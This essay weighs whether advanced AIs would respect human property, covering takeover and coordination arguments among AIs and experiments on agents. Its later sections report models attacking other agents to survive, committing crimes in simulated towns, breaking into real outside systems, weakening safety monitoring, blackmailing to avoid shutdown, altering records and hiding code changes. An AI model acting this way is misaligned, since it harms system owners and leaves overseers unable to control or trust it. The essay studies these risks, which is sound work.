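Yudkowsky argues that an AI that wanted all the sunlight would lose a little by leaving a gap for us, even though Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. He was answering people who thought that AIs would ignore Earth because the solar system has so much else in it. He compares leaving the gap to Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of his $170 billion, since being able to afford the money doesn't give Arnault a reason to hand it over.

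This is a serious problem for any argument that relies on human labour. It doesn't refute Assadi's argument, in which AIs would leave the woman's land alone because of how taking it would affect everyone else's property.

### Whether AIs would draw the line at humans

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could rob humans without alarming one another. If you see a farmer take eggs from a hen in his barn, you don't conclude that he might rob you. Likewise, they argue, an AI that took human property would still look trustworthy to other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares expect all AIs to prefer robbing humans to pretending that "slow-moving, stupid primates" own nearly everything on Earth.

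The comparison with farmers and hens leaves out how AIs would come to own property. The legal systems that protected farmers' land never gave hens property rights. AIs may start by buying from humans, working for them and owning shares in the same companies, with the same courts protecting both. Assadi asks why anyone in such a world would divide it into AIs and humans, when there could be many alliances that include both or, later, rival alliances of AIs.

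Grace thought the danger came from an obvious line between humans and robots. Such a line helps robbers coordinate, because each expects the others to take the same side. It also makes them less afraid of being robbed next, because the line is a natural place to stop. She therefore hoped for a wide range of robots and mixtures of robot and human, and warned against designing separate laws for the two groups. Assadi adds that denying AIs all rights would itself make the line more obvious. He mentions Haiti, where Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who ruled after the slave revolt, ordered the killing of all the French in 1804.

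However, the law that Salib and Goldstein propose would draw such a line. To keep humans safe, they would deny AIs any general right to privacy or to improve or copy themselves. There are good reasons for each of these limits, but together they give AIs a shared grievance and a legal definition of who belongs to which side. Assadi's proposal does this less, although he would accept a compromise in which companies own part of an AI's earnings.

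Even if AIs and humans had equal rights, the difference between a living person and a computer program would be at least as easy to see as the differences past societies used to decide whom they could rob. AIs looking for such a difference could use this one. But many equally visible differences never led to robbery, so this one doesn't show that AIs would rob humans.

### Whether AIs can check each other's promises

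AIs would have more reason to trust each other's promises to rob only humans if they could prove that they meant them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly build another AI that they all trusted. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans couldn't take part because humans couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

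Assadi doubts that AIs will trust each other so easily. According to bargaining theory, even rational parties may fail to agree because they can't safely reveal private information or can't bind their future selves. Sharing source code wouldn't be enough, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. He thinks the most interesting proposal is the treaty bot, an AI that the parties design together to enforce their agreement. But one party might hide a back door in it, and weaker parties might not be able to inspect it properly. Assadi concludes that AIs will coordinate better than humans do but won't eliminate the problem.

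Humans would be safe, though, only if AIs were quite bad at checking each other's intentions. In the earlier arithmetic, robbing the weak was worthwhile if each robber thought its own yearly risk would rise by less than about a quarter of a percentage point. AIs could reassure each other that much without reading each other's minds perfectly. The same methods could also help humans by letting AIs prove that they meant to honour human property, but humans would need an AI they could trust to do the checking.

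### Whether AIs must fear becoming obsolete

Assadi argues that newer AIs will make today's AIs obsolete, so a rule that only useful agents keep their property would eventually threaten today's AIs too. In his example, humans are the least capable group, followed by A, B and C AIs, and the A AIs can see that they will also be useless one day.

This works only for AIs that expect to want things after they stop working. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would qualify, since it could live on its investments and keep buying paperclips. An AI that cares only about finishing its current task wouldn't, and one that expects its successor to share its goals and inherit its wealth might not either. Assadi would give property rights only to AIs with fairly consistent, lasting goals, according to AXRP.

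Filan asked what would happen if some AIs could never become obsolete and did 60 per cent of the work, while less capable AIs did the rest. Assadi thought that if the more capable AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages. Filan pointed out that the more capable AIs could also kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the weaker AIs' computers. Assadi replied that computers are easy to wreck, so the weaker AIs could destroy their own first. They agreed that nobody knows how well AIs would guard these computers.

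Fear of successors may also fail to protect humans if AIs eventually reach a generation that nothing can improve on. That generation would have no successors to fear, so it could safely rob everyone less capable. The generation before it could foresee this, and would know that sparing humans wouldn't protect it later. The same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, as in a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. The argument is weaker if nobody knows when progress will end, and Assadi thinks that social change could make even technically perfect AIs obsolete. But an AI that thought it was probably in the last generation would have little reason for restraint.

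### Ants, pigs and the ice-cream seller

Humans don't trade with ants, and some people expect that AIs won't trade with us for similar reasons. Grace argued that the main obstacle to trading with ants is communication. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if we could explain the job and offer to pay them. AIs can talk to humans, so this obstacle wouldn't apply.

On the AXRP podcast, Filan suggested that AIs might develop ways of cooperating that humans can't understand, just as ants can't understand a company. Assadi replied that Amazon already uses legal structures and software that a man selling ice cream on the beach couldn't follow, but it doesn't take his ice cream. On this view, the weaker party keeps whatever level of property it can understand, provided both parties began in the same legal system.

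The example is weaker than it looks because Amazon isn't the strongest party. If it robbed the ice-cream seller, a court could punish it, and the judges, the police and most of Amazon's staff are people who think robbery is wrong. A better test would be a powerful group that no one could punish and that didn't care about the people it could rob. There are few historical cases of such a group respecting weaker people's property.

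Filan also pointed out that we kill pigs, which can't understand contracts but do in some sense want to stay alive. Assadi said that pigs don't respect others' lives either, so there is no shared rule for us to break. He added that most people have never considered that AIs might one day copy how we treat weaker creatures, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. However, people who work on AI risk have considered it, and Filan's impression was that most of them still aren't vegetarian. If he is right, a distant fear of being treated the same way may not change behaviour much.

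### Rules among agents without social drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who focuses on brain algorithms, has argued that human social instincts depend on specific innate brain machinery, and that an AI won't have anything similar unless its designers manage to build it in. This is close to Henrich's view that humans evolved to learn norms and care about them. AIs trained on human writing may pick up some of the same norms, but the difficult case is an AI that hasn't learned them.

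A critic in the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom* compares such AIs to human sociopaths, who are a small minority among people who will punish them. If sociopaths were the large majority, any judge, soldier or tax official might break the rules when it was profitable and safe. The critic also thinks most people have little idea how many ways there are to get away with theft, because they never seriously look for them, while a ruthless AI would look all the time. On this view, such AIs would have no norms, only rules backed by force, and the enforcers would also have to be forced to obey them.

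A reply defending the post argues that people avoid cheating mainly because it tends to fail. When cheating works, it spreads, as it did among students who used ChatGPT to do their schoolwork. It also says that property and contract law spread because they were useful, and that people came to care about them later. Another commenter points out that companies and states pursue their own interests fairly ruthlessly, yet institutions restrain them to some extent. The critic answers that humans run those organisations, and that companies often influence the rules meant to control them.

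The evidence from humans partly supports each side. The land reform in Benin suggests that institutions can change how people treat property, but the villagers were already able to internalise new norms. Kimbrough's software agents could follow a property convention he gave them, but he had built reciprocity into them. Selfish AIs could pay other AIs to act as police, but they would then need a way to make robbery less profitable for the police than their wages.

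### Losing property lawfully

AIs might also take human property without breaking any rule. If they could vote and copy themselves freely, they would soon outnumber human voters and could tax human wealth as heavily as they liked. Hanson noted that in a democracy you might worry about newcomers voting to change the law under which you prosper. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should vote. They observe that foreign companies and immigrants can't vote in many elections, yet governments rarely tax them into ruin, because the country would lose their business. Humans who no longer produced anything wouldn't have that protection.

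The fear of being next to lose property is also a weaker restraint here, because AIs could choose a rule that takes from humans without threatening most AIs. AIs that expected to become obsolete would worry about a tax on everyone who had done no useful work for ten years, but hardly any AIs would worry about a tax on land that houses no computers.

Existing rules could be enough to force people out of their homes. Suppose a house is worth $300,000 and the owner pays 1 per cent a year in property tax, or $3,000. If AIs wanted the land for power plants and the property's value rose to $30 million, she would owe $300,000 a year and might have to sell. She would then be rich by today's standards, but she would need another home in a market where AIs could outbid her.

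Respect for property protects people only if their property includes what they need to live, and some of what they need, such as sunlight, isn't anyone's property. In 1959 a Florida court allowed a Miami Beach hotel to build an extension that shaded its neighbour's swimming pool, because the neighbour had no legal right to the light. AIs that surrounded the Sun with solar panels might therefore kill everyone by blocking the sunlight, without violating any human's property rights.

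Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the general difficulty with a city that mice legally own. Its human residents must use most of the property for the mice's benefit and follow decisions that the mice make by running over a board with options written on it. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with nearly all the power, though nobody could say when. A small group can own much of a country while others do most of the work, as in Qatar, where foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population. But Qatar's citizens control the government and the security forces. People living off their property who had handed control of both to AIs would be in a position closer to that of the mice.

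### When one side is growing stronger

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states ever go to war, since fighting destroys things they could have divided. Salib and Goldstein use the same reasoning to explain why humans and AIs should be able to agree. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each would expect 40 per cent from fighting. Both would do better under any peaceful division that gave each side more than 40 per cent.

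But a deal that avoids war can still leave the weaker side with very little. These are the shares that humans could get in a peaceful division as AIs became stronger and war less destructive:

| Humans' chance of winning | Resources a war destroys | Humans' share in a peaceful deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% |
| 5% | 2% | 4.9% to 6.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% to 0.2% |

The critic of *Consider granting AIs freedom* calls such deals extortion, and notes that AIs could demand more later. The reply is that AIs would make the economy so much larger that humans could still retire comfortably. That may be true, since 0.1 per cent of an economy a thousand times larger would equal everything people have now. But humans would not own that share securely, because they would receive it only as long as AIs chose to keep paying.

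Fearon also identified a reason the two sides might fail to agree at all. If one side is growing stronger, it can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. Suppose that humans and AIs have 100 units to divide now and another 100 later. If they fight, each side loses 20 units, and the winner takes everything from then on. Humans have an 80 per cent chance of winning now but will have only a 10 per cent chance later.

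If humans fight now, they expect 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140. If they wait, AIs can expect 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70 from a later war, so they will insist on at least 70 of the second 100. Peace can then give humans at most 130, all of the first 100 and 30 of the second, so they do better to attack now. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans 150 and AIs 50 to war now, from which AIs can expect only 20. But when it came time to hand over half of the second 100, AIs would do better to fight.

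If the change were slower and humans' chance of winning fell only to 40 per cent, AIs would accept 40 of the second 100, and humans could get as much as 160 by keeping the peace. A gradual shift gives both sides time to agree on new terms, which supports Assadi's claim that slower AI progress makes property rights more useful.

AI property rights could also make the shift larger, because AIs could spend their earnings on weapons or on making themselves more capable. Salib and Goldstein would therefore make AIs' rights conditional on duties, such as not improving themselves without human oversight. This might keep the balance stable for a while, but only if humans can still withdraw the rights when AIs break the rules. If AIs are growing stronger anyway, their promise to fulfill those duties has the same weakness as their promise to share the second 100.

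### The conditions for a norm that covers humans

A property norm based only on incentives could protect human owners who produced nothing, but only if all of the following were true:

- There are many independent AIs or groups of AIs, and none of them could defeat the rest combined.
- They have lasting goals that wealth can serve, and they give considerable weight to the future.
- Most of the power belongs to AIs that might one day be among the weak themselves, or that depend on others who might.
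- AIs can't reliably assure one another that the robbery will stop with humans, either because the line between the groups is blurred or because their promises are hard to check.
- What they could take from humans is worth less than what they would lose through conflict, lost trade and less secure property.
- Some AIs gain enough from enforcing the rules to stop the first robber, and others can stop the enforcers from turning robber themselves.
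- The rules also limit taxes, threats and new laws aimed at humans, and they protect the sunlight, air and food that people need to live.
- Power shifts slowly enough, or promises are credible enough, that neither side gains by attacking before the norm is established.

If AIs still gained a lot from human work, trade could make up for some of these conditions failing. Even a single AI might then prefer peace, provided it couldn't easily win a war and didn't need the resources that keep humans alive.

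## How AI agents have treated property so far

Nobody has yet observed AIs that own property and are strong enough to take what humans own. Researchers have run small experiments in which software agents could guard food, rob each other or break rules. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their models had entered real computer systems without permission.

Some of the experimental agents start with no knowledge and use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. These agents never see human behaviour, so if they learn to leave each other's things alone, human values can't be the reason.

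Language models first learn by predicting huge amounts of human text, and their makers then train them to behave well. A language model that refuses to steal may be following a norm it learned from people, so its refusal is weak evidence of how an agent that never learned human norms would act. Theft by a language model is also hard to interpret, because people write a great deal about theft and the model may have learned to steal from that writing.

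### Agents that learned to hold territory

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve agents on a grid where apples grew. At each step, an empty spot had a 10 per cent chance of growing a new apple if more than four apples were nearby, a 1 per cent chance if there were one or two, and no chance if there were none. If agents stripped a patch, it therefore stayed bare until the next round. Each agent could also fire a beam, which earned no reward in itself but removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps.

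The researchers measured how many apples the group collected, how equally the agents shared them, how late in the round they were still finding apples, and how much time they spent in the game rather than removed from it.

At first the agents moved at random and collected plenty of apples. After about 900 rounds they had become so good at picking that they stripped the map, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as they had at first. Then they learned to use the beam to keep rivals away from scarce apples, and later they used it when apples were plentiful too. The game became less peaceful, but the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level because fewer agents were picking at any one time.

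In another version, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. It kept the others out of one part of the map, picked slowly enough for the apples to grow back, and collected more than the others. The other eleven stripped most of the remaining land. When all twelve had the beam but walls divided the map into regions with one entrance each, the agents' harvests became much less equal. The first agent to learn to guard an entrance could keep most of the apples for a long time. Dyson-Hudson and Smith's theory of foragers' territories would predict this, since a single entrance is easy to defend.

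So agents without human values can discover exclusion by trial and error. But they discovered only possession, because they held only what they could guard, and nothing in the experiment suggests that others would have stayed out of an unguarded patch. They also did not settle on a peaceful rule about who gives way. By late in training, each agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did, although the group would have collected the most if seven of the twelve had not used it.

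### Agents that learned to punish

A property norm also needs people to enforce it. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied enforcement with a rule about food. Each round put eight agents among berries of 24 colours. Berries were worth 4 points each, but one colour was poisonous. An agent that ate a poisonous berry got only 1 point from every berry, starting 100 steps later.

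Some groups had no rule. In others, eating berries of the poisonous colour gave an agent a mark that everyone else could see. A third set also had a "silly" rule, which marked agents for eating one of the harmless colours. Agents could punish each other with a beam that took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. Anyone who hit a marked agent received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The forbidden harmless berry was worth 4 points and an agent lost 35 if punished, so avoiding the berry gave a higher score on average once the chance of punishment rose above about 11 per cent.

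Groups without a rule never learned to avoid the poison, because it took effect too late for them to connect it with the berry. Groups with a rule first became good at punishing the right agents, and only then learned to leave forbidden berries alone. Groups that also had the silly rule ended up eating fewer forbidden berries, even though their rules forbade twice as many colours, and they were less likely to slip back into punishing the innocent. Köster and colleagues think the extra rule gave them more practice. But their total scores were higher only in the middle of training, because pointless punishments also lowered the scores. The later version of the study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, concludes more generally that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and follow norms.

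These agents learned to obey a rule and enforce it without having a conscience. But the researchers wrote the rule into the game and rewarded agents for punishing offenders. That reward removes the need to explain why anyone would confront a thief when doing so leaves them worse off, which is the problem Bowles and Gintis studied.

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) studied agents that could throw berries to each other. Those with a built-in fairness rule, based on the ideas of John Rawls, learned to give berries to worse-off neighbours more often than those without one. In both studies, the researchers chose the norm, and the agents learned from reward how to act on it.

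### What language models know about ownership

Language models already judge ownership much as people do. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 24 versions of language models and 108 people in China to divide 100 points among the claimants in each of 42 ownership disputes. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, the average similarity between a person and a model was 0.698, almost the same as the 0.700 between two people. The models' answers were more similar to each other, at 0.829.

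The models differed from people in some details. When someone made an object from another person's material, people gave the maker 43 fewer points if the material was gold than if it was grass, while the models gave only 21 fewer. In another story, one person uncovers a piece of amber, a wave carries it off before she can pick it up, and someone else finds and takes it. Most people gave the second finder everything. The models split into two groups, centred on 40 and 70 points for the second finder, so they gave more weight than people did to a claim without possession.

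These are judgements about ownership, and someone can judge correctly who owns a thing and still steal it. To learn whether models respect property, researchers have to test them in situations where they could take something that belongs to someone else.

### Robbery and rulers in simulated societies

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave land and food to nine agents that ran on GPT-3.5, a model now long outdated. Each day an agent could farm, trade, give something away or try to rob another agent. The victim could resist, in which case the stronger agent was more likely to win, or submit. An agent that submitted became the robber's permanent subordinate. The robber could then take what it wanted from the subordinate, and was supposed to protect it from everyone else. In runs with the standard settings, all the agents ended up under a single ruler. The table gives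 averages over 85 runs.

| Share of all actions | Before one agent ruled | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Offers to trade | 13.2% | 22.8% |

This resembles Hobbes's account of how people escape a war of all against all, as Dai and colleagues point out. But their prompts told the agents to be self-interested, and the simulation's rules didn't let a subordinate refuse its superior's robberies, so the agents were safer from each other but not from their ruler. They also weren't robbing out of need, since ten units of land produced an average of 5 units of food a day and an agent ate only 1. GPT-3.5 was trained on a great deal of writing about conquest and kings, and it may have been reproducing a familiar story.

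In a 2025 study, Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues found that groups of language-model agents form shared conventions without a ruler and can develop a collective bias that no single agent has (cited in Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, *Guardrails Between Agents*, 2026). Pairs of agents tried to choose the same name for something, and both lost if their choices differed. Like choosing a side of the road, this is easier to settle than property because nobody gains by breaking the rule.

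### Taking in order to survive

A thief gains most from stealing when it would otherwise die. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent died if it ran out of energy. Each agent could share energy with the other, or kill it and take its energy.

GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83 per cent of trials. When the researchers added a sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent.

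Masumori and Ikegami have thin evidence for their conclusion that some models have a survival instinct. They don't state the number of trials, but their averages and spreads are consistent with six per model, in which case GPT-4o's attacks would have fallen from five to one. The motive also looks more like a role that the model inferred from its prompt than an instinct, because one sentence can nearly eliminate it. The situation is also a poor test of respect for property, because many people would excuse theft in it, as Hume did for his shipwrecked sailors.

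### A town where crime was possible

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models for longer, running five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The agents could work, talk, vote on laws and commit crimes. Four of the towns each used a single model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mixture. According to Euronews (2026), the rules in every town forbade theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

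| Model in the town | Recorded crimes | Crimes per day | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 46 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | about 180 | at least 45 | 0 |

The first two counts come from Gizmodo, and the third comes from *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026). Grok's agents were all dead within four days, so crimes occurred in their town at about the same rate as in Gemini's. All the agents in the GPT-5-mini town also died, with little violence, and three survived in the mixed town. The agents seem to have died because they ran out of energy, not because of the crimes.

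These counts include punches, threats and arson, so they don't measure theft alone. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that Akkil and colleagues ran only one town for each model, so luck could explain part of the difference. They also note that reporting a crime had no effect and that committing one brought the criminal nothing of value. Claude's agents therefore had no real temptation to resist, and profit can't explain why Gemini's agents broke the rules so often. The mixed town is more informative about norms, because agents there behaved differently from agents running the same model in single-model towns. How well a model behaves seems to depend partly on its neighbours, as people's behaviour does during a blackout.

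### Whether punishment deters language models

Hyland-Wood and colleagues built their own version of the town, with ten agents running a newer Grok model. They made crime profitable by letting a thief take up to 40 of the credits agents used to buy energy. They compared a town without enforcement to two where victims and witnesses could report crimes and a proven report led to punishment. In one, the chance of proving a reported crime matched figures from New South Wales (21 per cent for theft). In the other, a signed record proved every genuine report. They ran each version five times, for three simulated days per run.

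One agent, called Anchor, had a profile telling it to stir up "productive conflict". It committed most of the crimes.

| Crimes over five runs | No enforcement | Uncertain proof | Certain proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Anchor | 152 | 249 | 251 |
| By the other nine agents | 39 | 18 | 9 |

Crime by the nine ordinary agents fell by about half when the researchers introduced punishment, then halved again when proof became certain. Anchor, an agent that was supposed to create conflict, treated being reported as more conflict and often took revenge on whoever had reported it.

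The punishments can't explain much of the fall, because agents reported few crimes. Only about 6 per cent of crimes led to punishment when proof was uncertain, and 4 per cent when it was certain. Every agent's prompt described how enforcement worked, and that description may have caused most of the fall. Most of the crimes were threats, so the result may not apply to theft. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed a system that blocks forbidden actions in advance, so they have some interest in finding that punishment is not enough, though they published all their runs.

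*Law in Silico* (2025) describes another simulated society, with statutes, courts and an adjustable level of corruption. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that crime there fell when agents expected harsher punishment. Incentives therefore have some effect on language models, but Anchor shows that punishment deters only an agent whose goals it would set back.

Agents sometimes avoid conflict without any threat. In an Anthropic study from August 2026 (also summarised by Hyland-Wood and colleagues), some groups of Claude agents building software together kept to their own files to avoid interfering with each other. This is close to an unplanned property convention, although human programmers do the same and the models had presumably read about it. Agents with incompatible goals were less restrained, and some escalated to sabotage. In one experiment, agents settled a dispute over territory by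 competing on performance, and the losers stood down, although the winner had chosen measures that favoured itself.

Anthropic also let Claude agents buy and sell real belongings on behalf of 69 employees for a week, and the agents closed 186 deals. Employees represented by stronger models got better results, and those with weaker models didn't notice that they had done worse. No one stole anything, but the experiment is a small example of how people could lose wealth to more capable AIs even when everyone follows the rules.

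### Real systems that belonged to someone else

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. The models were instructed to attack practice targets and, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they had some reason to think the targets had no real owners.

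But this can't explain all of it. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still attacked. Anthropic adds that its models stuck to the exercises, never tried to hide what they had done, and sometimes tried to stop.

Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes further cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped, though Anthropic considered the effects minimal.

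OpenAI's agents have also gone beyond their permissions. During one evaluation, for which OpenAI had relaxed some safeguards, several agents contacted each other, and most of those present joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In October, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

Entering someone's computer system without permission is more like trespass than theft, and there is no sign in these accounts that an agent wanted to keep anything for itself. The models crossed boundaries to finish a task. This still endangers owners, because an agent can do a lot of damage without wanting their property. It also means that knowing the human rules of ownership isn't enough to make a model follow them when they conflict with its instructions.

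The incidents are weak evidence for or against Assadi's proposal, because the agents had no property of their own to protect and no reason to expect future dealings with the owners. He could fairly reply that the incidents show how AIs behave without the incentives he recommends. We also can't tell from them how common such behaviour is. Anthropic had to search hundreds of millions of transcripts to find its cases, but most of those conversations would have given a model no chance to trespass.

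Newer models seem to behave better in at least one such situation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report on replays of an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude model had attacked outside systems during a test. That model began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, while newer Claude models did so in 0 to 13 per cent.

### Respect for property as a learned norm

AIs might learn from people to respect property and internalise the norm, as Henrich thinks children do, rather than respect it out of self-interest or an evolved feeling. Such an AI would leave an unguarded bicycle alone whether or not it had property of its own, so humans would depend much less on the incentives among AIs.

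Some experiments suggest that models can apply norms learned in training to situations unlike the training examples. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down in fictional scenarios. To address this, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to give good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, although the training had never put the model itself in a dilemma. Training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised scores on that test but didn't improve behaviour in separate audits.

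Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also found that explanations matter. They trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual training in good behaviour. Two models given the same later training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. This suggests that a model might learn more about property from an explanation of why people leave each other's things alone than from a long list of things not to take.

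Text can also teach the opposite. Anthropic thinks the blackmail came mainly from internet writing that portrays AIs as evil and keen to preserve themselves, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Human writing also contains centuries of arguments for taking land from people the writers looked down on, so a model that learns property norms from it could also learn those exceptions.

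Good results on one test do not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. After the models had improved on the original blackmail scenarios, Anthropic published case studies of other failures, including altering records and hiding a code change. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A situation in which AIs could take property from humans who can no longer defend it would be very different from today's training examples, and no one can safely test AIs in it beforehand.

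A learned norm would also have to survive in later models. Children learn about ownership from many adults, but a few companies decide what a model learns. AIs may one day make those decisions themselves, which could cause the drift in values that Assadi expects.

Even a small failure rate could be serious. If copies of one model had a million chances a day to take something safely and resisted 99.99 per cent of the time, they would still commit 100 thefts a day. A human society with that record could catch the few thieves because most of their neighbours would be honest. But Anthropic's August study found that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices, so an argument that persuades one copy to take something may persuade most of the others, including any that are supposed to stop the theft.
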